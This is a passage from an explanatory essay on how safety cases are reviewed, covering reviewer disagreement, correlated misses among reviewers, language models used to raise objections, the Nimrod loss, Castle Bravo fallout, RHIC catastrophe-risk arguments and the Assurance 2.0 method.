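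| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing all European airspace as one system | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

(The reviewers later agreed that one of A's objections to the waste case was mistaken.)

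In the first case, the makers claimed to have direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid. They gave four premises, but three of them established only that somebody had specified aspects of the training. A reader can see this fault without any knowledge of aviation. Even so, the reviewers' lists were very different. Each reviewer marked two passages in that case as ambiguous or misleading, but they chose different passages.

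The figure of 4 in 29 overstates how much the reviewers disagreed. The argument repeated one bad inference many times, and A marked the first few instances and ignored the rest, while B marked them all. It is also unclear what the faults meant for safety, because Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments and did not judge the systems, and a safe airspace can have a badly written safety case. Nobody knew how many faults there were in total. Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would judge arguments with known fallacies, which could produce a detection rate.

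Researchers have since used language models to raise extra challenges. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) tested four models as reviewers of safety cases and similar documents. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best. The models could detect and describe some problems, but some of their comments were invented and others were too general to be useful. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these weaknesses may not last. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) described existing methods for finding defeaters with language models as promising but limited in coverage and still reliant on human judgement.

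Human judgement is an unreliable standard here. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) used 171 defeaters that a language model generated for two industrial cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider at CERN from its own beam. One CERN defeater is that the argument relies entirely on a single monitoring system to detect a dangerous loss of beam. Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on whether it identified a flaw, located it in the argument and explained why it mattered.

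The experts often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, was never higher than 0.442, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means agreement only as often as chance would predict. They gave the same score 56 per cent of the time on whether the cruise-control defeaters explained why the flaw mattered, and chance alone would have produced about 57 per cent. Chance agreement was likely because both experts gave most defeaters high scores. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software on the defeaters the experts agreed about, and it was more consistent with each expert than the experts were with each other.

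That could save a lot of work, but the software assesses how specific and reasonable a doubt looks, not what share of a system's real flaws the doubts cover. A model could produce 171 well-formed objections to a pump's safety case and omit the one about clock changes. A long list might still reassure people, because a file that answers fifty easy objections looks more impressive than one that answers five hard ones, even if the pump is worse. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends that people record why they included each defeater and, if they dismissed it, why.

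### Why extra reviewers help less than expected

If five reviewers each miss half of all flaws, all five will miss a given flaw only about 3 per cent of the time, provided that their misses are independent and every flaw is equally hard to find.

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, which shows what happens when the difficulty varies. They were writing about programs, but the mathematics applies equally to reviewers. Let *m* be the probability that a reviewer misses a particular flaw. Two reviewers who work separately will both miss it with probability *m*². The probability that both miss a flaw picked at random is therefore the average of *m*² over all flaws, and by the definition of variance

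average of *m*² = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*

The first term on the right is the probability that both reviewers would miss a flaw if their misses were independent. The second is zero if all flaws are equally hard to find, and positive otherwise. So if some flaws are harder to find than others, two reviewers from the same pool will miss the same flaw more often than they would if their misses were independent, even if they never speak to each other.

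Suppose reviewers miss half of the flaws 10 per cent of the time and the other half 90 per cent of the time. The average is still 50 per cent, but the variance is 0.16, so two reviewers both miss a flaw 41 per cent of the time, where independence would predict 25. With more reviewers the gap becomes enormous:

| Number of reviewers | Chance that all miss a flaw, if independent | Chance with shared difficulty |
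|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 5 | 3% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 6% |

The first few reviewers find nearly all the easy flaws, leaving mostly hard ones for the rest. If five reviewers have missed a flaw, it is almost certainly a hard one, and a sixth has a 90 per cent chance of missing it too. A regulator would have to hire 27 reviewers to reduce the risk that all of them miss a flaw to 3 per cent, which five reviewers would achieve if their misses were independent.

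These numbers are deliberately extreme. If each reviewer had a 40 per cent chance of missing half of the flaws and a 60 per cent chance of missing the rest, five reviewers would all miss a given flaw about 4 per cent of the time, which is close to the independent figure. The problem grows as flaws vary more in how hard they are to find, and the medical experiments suggest that they vary a fair amount.

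Shared difficulty also distorts the fish-counting method. If there were 100 flaws of the extreme kind, two reviewers would each find about 50, and about 41 of those would be the same because both would find mostly the easy ones. The method would then estimate a total of 61 flaws, which is 39 too low. The estimate of 190 risks at the warfarin clinic could be too low for the same reason. It could also be too high if the two workshops found few of the same risks because their methods directed them to different kinds of risk.

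Engineers had hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. This works well only if the versions rarely fail together. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, for a simplified system that decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and Knight and Leveson then ran all of them on a million random inputs.

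Six of the programs never failed, and most of the others failed on fewer than one input in a thousand. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

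The experiment had students write programs for one small problem, which is a different task from criticising a program, so we can't assume the factor of ten applies to safety review. But it does show that keeping people apart is not enough to make their mistakes independent. A regulator who commissions two separate reviews therefore has to give some further reason for multiplying their miss rates.

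Choosing different kinds of reviewer can help a great deal. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to people who work in different ways and so find different things difficult. If a software engineer misses 10 per cent of a pump's dosing faults and 90 per cent of its dangerous materials, and a toxicologist does the reverse, the chance that both miss a flaw of either kind is 9 per cent. If the two kinds are equally common, two such software engineers would both miss a flaw 41 per cent of the time, and five would all miss it 30 per cent of the time. By the same logic, asking one language model for objections five times is likely to be much less useful than asking a language model, a nurse and a repair technician once each.

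### How the Nimrod's safety case passed

Three organisations were involved in the safety case for XV230, the Nimrod that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. BAE Systems wrote most of it. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft was the customer and had to accept the work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, described their roles in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

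BAE Systems left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", often with only a vague recommendation for further work. At a meeting in 2004 its representatives gave the customer the impression that they had finished the task, and did not reveal how much remained. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ gave its approval without reading them.

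According to Haddon-Cave, nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. He believes that if they had prepared it with proper care, they would have found the danger of fuel reaching a hot-air duct, and the aircraft would not have been lost.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence of safety, but anyone who knew the aircraft's history already had that evidence. If reviewers approve a safety case because of that history, their approval adds no evidence, though to an outsider it looks like a second, independent reason for confidence.

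The number of organisations was also misleading. If three reviewers each have an even chance of finding a fault and their misses are independent, the fault gets past all three one time in eight. If only one of them examines the case, it gets past half the time. The two who did not read the reports could not have caught an error in them, however expert they were. Eckhardt and Lee's model does not cover this situation, because it assumes that every reviewer examines the case. To find out how many reviewers a case has had, an inspector might start by asking each listed reviewer what they read and what they objected to.

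### Looking for reasons to approve

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson argues that engineers who have to make the case that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is safe and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. Honest people are as prone to this confirmation bias as anyone else. Leveson would have engineers spend their effort on traditional hazard analysis instead, where they begin with an accident, such as a patient's overdose, and work out every way the system could cause it.

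Many safety engineers accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writes that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Hobbs ran an experiment on a narrower question, whether the notation engineers use for an argument influences its structure.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the makers can keep arguing for safety as long as someone else has the job of showing that the system is unsafe. Bloomfield and his colleagues' search for defeaters is one version of this approach. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming the "safety case" the "risk case" to remind people what they should be looking for. The reply seems right, if incomplete, because a reviewer looking for a fatal flaw has less reason to stop at the first reassuring answer.

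Telling reviewers to be hostile may not raise the detection rate much. The medical reviewers had no obvious stake in the papers they read, and journals expect them to be critical, yet they reported only a quarter to a third of the serious errors. Confirmation bias in the authors' favor is unlikely to explain most of the errors they missed. Lack of time, knowledge or attention probably explains more, and an instruction to be hostile gives reviewers none of these. An experimenter could measure the effect by giving the same flawed safety case to two groups, asking one to assess it and the other to show that the system is unsafe.

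Regulators could also measure how many flaws their reviewers find. Airport managers test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. With the maker's agreement, a regulator could plant a few flaws in the panel's copy of a safety case, then remove them before anyone relies on the document. If the panel found nine out of ten planted flaws in dosing but only two out of ten in the materials, the regulator would know to assign another reviewer to the materials. It is difficult to make planted flaws as hard to find as real ones, and the test can only include flaws that somebody has already thought of.

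## Failure modes that nobody raises

Some pumps will be unsafe for a reason nobody in the discussion could have imagined, and even the best reviewers will pass them. The survival formula gives an idea of how much danger this leaves.

### What perfect challengers would miss

Let *u* be the share of unsafe pumps whose fatal flaw nobody present could conceive of, and let *c* be the reviewers' detection rate for the rest. The overall detection rate *d* is then *c*(1 − *u*), so it can never be higher than 1 − *u*. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 pumps are unsafe and that reviewers wrongly reject 10 per cent of the safe ones. If *u* is one half, perfect challengers catch 50 of the unsafe pumps and pass the other 50, along with 810 safe ones. An accepted pump then has a 5.8 per cent chance of being unsafe. In general, perfect challengers leave

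P(unsafe, given survival) = *pu* / [*pu* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

With *p* and *f* at 10 per cent, good and perfect challengers compare as follows:

| Share of unsafe pumps with an inconceivable flaw | Danger if reviewers catch 80% of the rest | Danger if reviewers catch all the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 5.8% |

In the last row, replacing good reviewers with perfect ones lowers the danger only from 6.9 to 5.8 per cent. The regulator would do better to keep the good reviewers and add people who can think of half the missing flaws, which would lower the danger to 4.7 per cent. Even with perfect reviewers, the danger would fall to 1 per cent only if *u* were about 8 per cent or less.

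The value of *u* depends on who reviews the system. Three cardiologists might never think of clock changes, which would occur to many software engineers. Other flaws depend on facts that nobody has discovered yet, and inviting more reviewers will not help with those.

Makers can sometimes protect patients from such flaws with a safeguard that works whatever the cause. For example, if a pump's reservoir never held enough insulin to kill the patient, no software fault could deliver a fatal overdose, even one nobody had thought of. This kind of design lowers *p* in the formula. If only 5 per cent of designs were unsafe and *u* were still one half, perfect challengers would leave a danger of 2.8 per cent instead of 5.8.

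### Unconceived alternatives

Scientists often argue by elimination. They list the possible explanations, refute all but one and accept the one that remains. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out a century ago that this method can fail if the list is incomplete. For example, refuting the idea that light is a stream of particles proves that it is a wave only if light could not be anything else. Physicists have since concluded that neither picture is adequate.

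In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford supported this worry with an argument from history. Scientists have repeatedly ruled out the rivals they knew about and accepted the remaining theory, even though one they hadn't thought of fitted their evidence about as well. Newton's contemporaries could not have considered Einstein's theory of gravity, though it was consistent with nearly everything they had observed. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing serious alternatives to their own fundamental theories.

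This is the problem of unconceived alternatives. *What you don't know can't hurt you* (Chakravartty, 2007) describes it as combining two older challenges to scientific realism, the view that our best theories are at least roughly true. One is that the same data can support different theories. The other is that scientists have often accepted theories that later turned out to be false.

Some critics reply that Stanford's evidence concerns individuals. Ruhmkorff (2011) explains in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* that if particular scientists fail to think of an alternative, it doesn't follow that science as a whole will. Thousands of people with different training may work on a theory for decades. But this reply is less reassuring about a safety review, in which a few people may have a few weeks.

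According to *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”*, Stanford's induction draws on every field and period of science. Another reply, which Ruhmkorff (2019) makes in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem*, is that this does not give us evidence of plausible unconceived alternatives in any particular field. Similarly, it would be unfair to conclude that a pump has an unimagined flaw because an airliner's brakes once had one. Ruhmkorff still thinks that realists have to provide evidence that there are probably no such alternatives, and that they may have it in the long run. A maker who claims that a pump is safe has much the same burden.

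Stanford accepts that reasoning by elimination usually works in everyday life. A mechanic who has ruled out the battery and the fuel can often be confident that the starter motor is at fault, because cars fail in a limited number of ways and mechanics have seen most of them. Finding the ways a new version of an old pump could fail is probably closer to the mechanic's problem than to Newton's, but that may not be true for a kind of machine that nobody has operated before.

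Bayesians make room for the unimagined with a "catch-all" hypothesis, which covers every possibility that nobody has spelled out. Suppose we think there is a 90 per cent chance that a pump is safe, a 5 per cent chance that it has a flaw of a familiar kind, and a 5 per cent chance that it has a flaw nobody has conceived. Perfect reviewers then rule out the familiar flaws. The probability we had given to those flaws passes to the other two hypotheses in proportion, so the chance that the pump is safe rises to 94.7 per cent and the catch-all rises to 5.3. (The earlier figure was 5.8 because it allowed for safe pumps that reviewers wrongly reject.)

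The review has therefore cut the chance that the pump is unsafe almost in half, while slightly raising the chance of an unimagined flaw. If we had left out the catch-all, we would now be certain that the pump was safe. If we had included it with a probability of zero, no later evidence could have raised that probability, because Bayes's theorem multiplies the starting probability and any multiple of zero is zero.

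The catch-all is awkward to use in science because a physicist cannot work out how likely an observation would be if some unspecified theory were true. This is less of a problem in a safety review. If a pump has a flaw that nobody can conceive of, we know that the reviewers will almost certainly not raise it. But we still don't know how much probability to give the catch-all.

### The premise that all hazards are known

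In a safety case, the catch-all enters at the step from claims about individual hazards to the claim that the whole system is safe. The makers of the insulin pump argue that it is safe because they have dealt with each of eight hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby want every such step to be deductive, meaning that if the narrower claims are true, the broader one must be true. The eight claims don't guarantee that the pump is safe, because a ninth hazard might exist.

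Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require a "side-claim" that the makers have identified all the hazards and considered them individually and in combination. Even eight hazards can combine in 247 ways, so this is a lot to claim. The makers may support the side-claim with evidence that they diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. They may also leave it unsupported, as long as they label it an assumption.

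Many safety cases leave the side-claim unstated. Writing it down helps because a challenger can then attach a defeater to it, but the evidence for it is mostly about how people searched. The two hospital teams that studied antibiotics both used an accepted method and still overlooked omitted doses. An auditor who checked only whether each team had followed the method would have found nothing wrong.

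Mathematical proof has the same limit. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the computer scientist Cliff Jones, who said that one can prove at most that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether the specification does something useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

### Estimating how much is missing

Reviewers can sometimes estimate how many flaws they have all missed, even though they can't list them. One way is capture-recapture, a method also used to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws in a safety case, another finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws on the first reviewer's list, and so probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 20 × 15 / 10, or 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different flaws, which leaves about 5 that neither has seen.

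The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the reviewers had found 8 flaws in common, it would be about 10 unseen flaws, and if they had found 12 in common, only 2. The estimate may also be too low, as at the warfarin clinic, because some flaws are harder to find than others.

The other method comes from Turing and Good's wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Suppose hospitals have sent 100 reports of pump failures, and 12 failure modes appear in only one report each. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next report has a 12 per cent chance of describing a failure mode that nobody has reported.

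The estimate works because a report picked at random from the 100 has a 12% chance of describing a failure mode that appears in none of the other 99. The next report should have about the same chance of describing a new failure mode if it comes from the same sort of hospitals using the same sort of pump. The estimate does not show whether that probability comes from one fairly common unreported failure mode or a thousand rare ones, or whether any of them would kill a patient.

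Both methods use what people noticed once or twice to estimate what they would notice if they kept looking, so neither can detect a flaw to which everyone is blind. Suppose the safety case contains another 50 flaws that neither reviewer could notice. The reviewers would still find 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, and the estimate would still be 30, although the true total was 80. If nurses always mistake a reaction to the pump's material for a symptom of the patient's illness, they will never report it, and the 100 reports will be the same whether or not the material is dangerous.

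Incident reports can include failures that no reviewer imagined, so a regulator can compare them with the lists reviewers drew up beforehand. In the antibiotics study, 9 of the 22 incidents (41 per cent) were of kinds that neither team had foreseen. This share doesn't measure *u*, because most of those incidents were presumably minor and the hospital's staff knew about omitted doses. But it suggests that one half is not an absurd figure for a small panel. The comparison is possible only when failures are frequent enough to count and leave people able to report them.

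### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted an explosion of 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the actual explosion was 15 megatons. Fallout overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation and fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

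People often cite the Castle Bravo nuclear test as an example of a failure mode that nobody raised. The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium, and in the usual story the designers overlooked a reaction in the heavier one, lithium-7, which made the bomb release more energy than predicted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) tell it this way in *Probing the Improbable* to show how an expert model can fail even when the stakes are high.

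But Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, write that this explanation is false. It was easy to believe because a physics journal published one of the first estimates of how readily lithium-7 produces tritium, a fuel for fusion, on the day of the test, and by July scientists at Los Alamos had raised the figure more than sixfold. But when Bates and Chadwick's laboratory recalculated the explosion with modern software, it found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. At their request, colleagues at the Livermore laboratory checked this with separate software and got similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other deficiency in the original calculations, perhaps in how they described materials at extreme pressures, and think the real reason may never be fully understood.

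The islanders were in danger because the fallout was wrongly predicted to miss the inhabited islands, not because the yield was unexpected. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history based on the task force's records, report that the designers had warned eleven days before the test that the yield might reach 15 megatons. The task force based its measures for protecting people on the maximum possible yield. Kunkle and Ristvet conclude that the fallout prediction would have failed even if the bomb had performed as designed.

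To make that prediction, planners treated the radioactive debris as a column 15 miles wide that reached up to the base of the stratosphere. They expected debris that rose higher to stay up until it was too dispersed and weak to do harm. Scientists had accounted for only about 5 per cent of the debris from a 10-megaton test in 1952, which seemed to support this model. But Bravo's cloud spread to 75 miles across within ten minutes, and large particles fell quickly from its head. Potentially lethal fallout reached the nearest islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours.

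The planners had tried to be cautious. They counted twelve hours of fallout instead of the usual six, allowed for smaller particles than earlier studies had, and widened the danger zone by five degrees on each side. These margins covered errors in the quantities they were worried about, but none allowed for a source of debris several times wider than the one in the model.

Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the 1952 cloud, reported in July 1953 that some fallout might have come from the cloud's stratospheric head. The planners thought such particles would take more than twelve hours to fall and would be harmless by then. Kunkle and Ristvet write that the planners saw this as more of an academic problem than a safety problem. So the challenge was conceivable, and Plank had made part of it, but the review did not uphold it. In the formula, this is a failure of *c*, not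 a case of *u*.

The difference matters because taking Plank's report more seriously might have helped, but that remedy doesn't work for a flaw nobody has thought of. People also have to diagnose an accident correctly before they can add its cause to their list of hazards. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission publicly blamed a shift in the wind, although the forecast had been accurate to within its normal error. A planner who learned only to watch the wind or study lithium-7 would not have learned to expect fallout from the head of the cloud.

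### The safety argument for the RHIC collider

In 1999 some people feared that a new machine in New York State, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), might destroy the Earth. It would smash gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. One fear was that a collision might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter that would convert everything it touched into more of itself. Another was that it might trigger vacuum decay. If empty space is not in its most stable state, a violent enough event could start a change that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

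The laboratory consulted four physicists, whose *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason for delay. Jaffe and colleagues thought theory strongly suggested that the machine would not trigger vacuum decay, but that theory alone could not give a compelling limit on the risk. They based their limit on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that collide with one another naturally. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions had already happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, and RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed us, the physicists put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

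RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that this kind of argument is flawed, because our own survival can't show that events such as vacuum decay are rare. Nobody can observe a place that vacuum decay has already reached, so any observers would find themselves in a region that had so far escaped, even if decay typically destroyed a region every 10,000 years.

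Someone could have noticed this flaw in 1999. The physicist Brandon Carter had written about such selection effects in 1974, and philosophers had discussed them since. But nobody noticed it until someone who knew that literature looked at the collider's safety argument.

Tegmark and Bostrom proposed a repair that uses the date the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were common, regions of space would seldom last long enough to form late planets, so most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They multiplied the rate at which habitable planets form by the chance that a region survives until then, and calculated how likely a date as late as the Earth's would be for different rates of catastrophe. They ruled out a rate above about one catastrophe per billion years with 99.9 per cent confidence. Jaffe and colleagues'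 review suggested that natural collisions would cause such disasters at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator. Dividing by 1,000 gives a risk from accelerators of at most one in a trillion per year.

The repair soon drew criticism too. Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, wrote in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the published version contained a "fundamental error". If catastrophes strike existing planets at a constant rate, early and late planets are equally likely to survive for any given time, so we can't infer the rate from the Earth's age. The argument works only if a catastrophe also stops planets from forming there later, which vacuum decay would do but a passing asteroid would not. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent, among others, for spotting loopholes, and use the Earth's formation date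 mainly for vacuum decay. For black holes and strangelets, they rely on the survival of other planets and old stars, whose destruction we could have lived to see.

Kent also disputed the factor of 1,000. On sufficiently conservative assumptions, the original review supported only a factor of 10, which would weaken the limit to one in ten billion per year. Both limits are very low, but they are far higher than the original limit for vacuum decay. Over ten years, a risk of one in a trillion per year adds up to 10⁻¹¹, about 5 × 10²⁴ times the original limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Because these are upper limits and not estimates, the change means that people had much weaker grounds for the number they had accepted, not that the collider became more dangerous.

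Kent had found other mistakes before the collider started running. According to his *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), a separate group of physicists had calculated that the chance of a strangelet disaster in ten years was below 2 × 10⁻⁸, and concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But 500 million years is 50 million periods of ten years, and 50 million times 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1. The limit therefore allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time. Jaffe and colleagues had made a similar mistake in their first version and corrected it after Kent's criticism. Kent believed that the government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the uncorrected version, and knew of no attempt to obtain fresh approval.

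Experts accepted a flawed argument in both the Bikini and RHIC cases, but the prediction about the islands was false, while the claim that the collider was safe seems to have been true. Finding a flaw in an argument removes a reason to believe its conclusion but doesn't show that the conclusion is false. How much to believe it then depends on what other support it has. The fallout prediction depended heavily on one model of the cloud, whose main evidence came from one earlier test. The case against strangelets had several supports. Kent noted in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that possible flaws in the cosmic-ray limits did not affect the theoretical arguments that dangerous strangelets do not exist and that the collider could not make them.

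RHIC collided its last beams in February 2026, after a quarter of a century of experiments that Dunlop and Fischer (2026) recount in *The many lives of RHIC*. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, those years are little evidence that the reviewers were right, because nobody would have survived to observe the outcome if they had been wrong.

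## Requiring that no credible doubt remain

When the RHIC collider began running, philosophers had already published the kind of reasoning that later undermined one of its safety arguments, but the reviewers had stopped after answering the objections they knew about. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, under which people may accept a safety case only when they are confident that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This should bring acceptance closer to truth, because reviewers must also consider doubts they might have missed.

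### From evidence to acceptance

Bloomfield and Rushby treat a safety argument as an informal proof, so they want every step to be deductive. If the narrower claims only "strongly suggest" the broader one, they argue, the step is either a fallacy or missing a premise, and a safety flaw could lie in the gap. For example, "400 tests found no excessive dose" does not entail "the insulin pump never gives an excessive dose". The maker could make this step deductive by adding the premise that the tests covered every condition that affects the dose. This premise is much more doubtful than the test results, so the conclusion is no more certain than before, but a reviewer can now challenge the premise directly.

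When presenting evidence, the maker first states what somebody measured, and then separately what the measurement means for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby show why with a story from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force asked statisticians where to add armour to its aircraft. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the engines, because the figures covered only planes that had survived, and those hit in the engines had mostly not come back. Assessors who keep the two claims apart are more likely to notice when the measurement does not support the conclusion drawn from it. They then judge how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its denial, for example with Good's measure.

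Next come the challenges. A reviewer may begin with something as vague as "I think there is something wrong here", which counts as a defeater nobody has investigated yet. Somebody must then look into it, and there are three possible results:

- The investigators sustain the defeater by giving a sound argument that it is correct. The maker must then change the argument, and perhaps the pump.
- They refute it, often by attaching a second defeater to the first. They can leave both in the file, so that later reviewers with the same worry can read the answer.
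- They find that it is correct but too small to matter, and accept it as a residual doubt.

When a claim fails, the claims that rest on it lose their support but may still be true. Suppose the pump's makers argue that patients will never go without insulin because the battery lasts a week. If the battery lasts only two days, the conclusion might still be true, because a loud alarm could protect the patients, but it is unsupported until somebody makes that argument.

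Residual doubts are unavoidable. An aircraft might tolerate the failure of one sensor, and its history might show that this is enough, but two could always fail on the same flight. For each doubt they accept, developers must show that the chance of having judged it wrongly, combined with its worst consequences, is below some threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby sort the risks into four grades:

- Significant: a single doubt exceeds the threshold. Developers may not accept it and have to remove or reduce the risk.
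- Minor: a single doubt is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it.
- Manageable: a group of minor doubts is small enough to stay below the threshold in total.
- Negligible: even many doubts of this kind would not matter, such as a software tool's complaints about programming style.

They give the example of warnings that a program-checking tool can't settle, so people have to check them by hand. Ten such warnings might be acceptable, but not a hundred. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an injury and the threshold were 1 in 500, ten would add up to about 1 in 1,000, which is below the threshold, and a hundred to about 1 in 100, which is above it.

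When only negligible and manageable doubts remain, and the assessors are confident that nothing else could change the decision, the justification is "indefeasible" and the work can stop. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, recommend that the evaluators then write a "sentencing statement", which sets out how they understand the system, what they think of the case and what they have decided.

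### What "indefeasible" means to philosophers and engineers

Bloomfield and Rushby borrowed the word from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, where it has a stronger meaning. In 1963 Edmund Gettier argued that a justified belief can be true by luck, and so fall short of knowledge. For example, a nurse reads on a pump's display that it has just given four units of insulin. The reading is correct, but only by chance, because the display froze yesterday. Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that knowledge also requires that there be no true defeater, which is a fact that would destroy the person's justification if they learned it. The fact that the display is frozen is a true defeater, so the nurse does not know the dose.

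A fact can defeat a justification in the philosophers' sense even if nobody ever discovers it. The engineers' sense requires the people involved to be confident that no credible defeater remains. In the earlier example of the false dose limit, both parties assumed that ten units of insulin was safe for every patient, though it could kill a small child. Until somebody asked about children, they could sincerely have called their justification indefeasible in the engineers' sense, although it was defeasible in the philosophers' sense all along.

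The philosophers' standard is also too strict in one respect, because some true defeaters are misleading. Suppose a respected engineer has called the pump dangerous after confusing it with another model. The engineer did say so, and a hospital that heard only this would reasonably lose confidence in a good pump. Philosophers have had to refine their definitions to exclude such cases. Bloomfield and Rushby avoid this problem by considering only doubts that could change the decision after proper investigation.

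They had little choice but to weaken the standard, since nobody can inspect every fact to rule out defeaters. So it matters whether anyone can check the confidence itself.

People can partly check whether a company is right to be confident that no credible doubt remains. If it has declared 200 cases indefeasible, and somebody later found a doubt in ten of them that would have changed the decision, its confidence was misplaced at least 5 per cent of the time. But such a record includes only the doubts that somebody found, and testing the assessors with planted flaws would have a similar limit. Bloomfield and Rushby describe an evaluation as a "case about the case". Reviewers could attach defeaters to that too, but they would eventually have to stop and rely on their own judgement.

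The result also depends on which doubts people regard as credible. The planners at Bikini had read Harold Plank's report that fallout might come from the head of the cloud, and thought this possibility mattered little for safety. Under Assurance 2.0 they might have graded it as a negligible residual doubt, but they would have had to write down why, and an outsider could then have questioned their reason. This is an advantage over a review that records only whether the claim survived.

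### Why nine out of ten is not 90 per cent

Assurance 2.0 also allows eliminative argumentation, the approach of Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, who count the doubts that people have eliminated. Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 to establish a theory by refuting every reason why it might be false. The pump's makers would start from "the pump is unsafe" and try to refute it. If they succeed, it follows by ordinary logic that the pump is safe. In practice they refute only the reasons they can list, so they still need the premise that the list is complete.

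Suppose the makers list ten doubts about the pump and eliminate nine, which Goodenough and his co-authors would write as 9|10. This doesn't mean that the pump is 90 per cent likely to be safe, because the score counts every doubt equally. Imagine that nine of the doubts each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a fatal flaw and the other had a 1 in 2 chance. The score would be 9|10 whether the makers eliminated the nine small doubts or the large one and eight of the small ones, but the remaining chance of a fatal flaw from the list would be 50 per cent in the first case and 0.1 per cent in the second.

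The makers can also change the score without learning anything. If they divide one of the eliminated doubts into eleven narrower ones, perhaps one for each month of testing, 9|10 becomes 19|20. The count is still useful as a record of progress, as long as readers look at which doubts are left as well as how many.

### Graydon and Holloway's critique

Many engineers still want a number for how confident they should be. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tested twelve proposals for calculating one by altering the proposers' own examples. Bloomfield and Rushby report that every proposal could produce implausible results.

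One proposal concerned a system whose safety depended on a complete list of hazards. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. Other methods average the confidence in several claims, so nineteen strong claims can hide a very weak one. Rearranging the argument also changes the average. Two claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger one into ten claims at 95 per cent each raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

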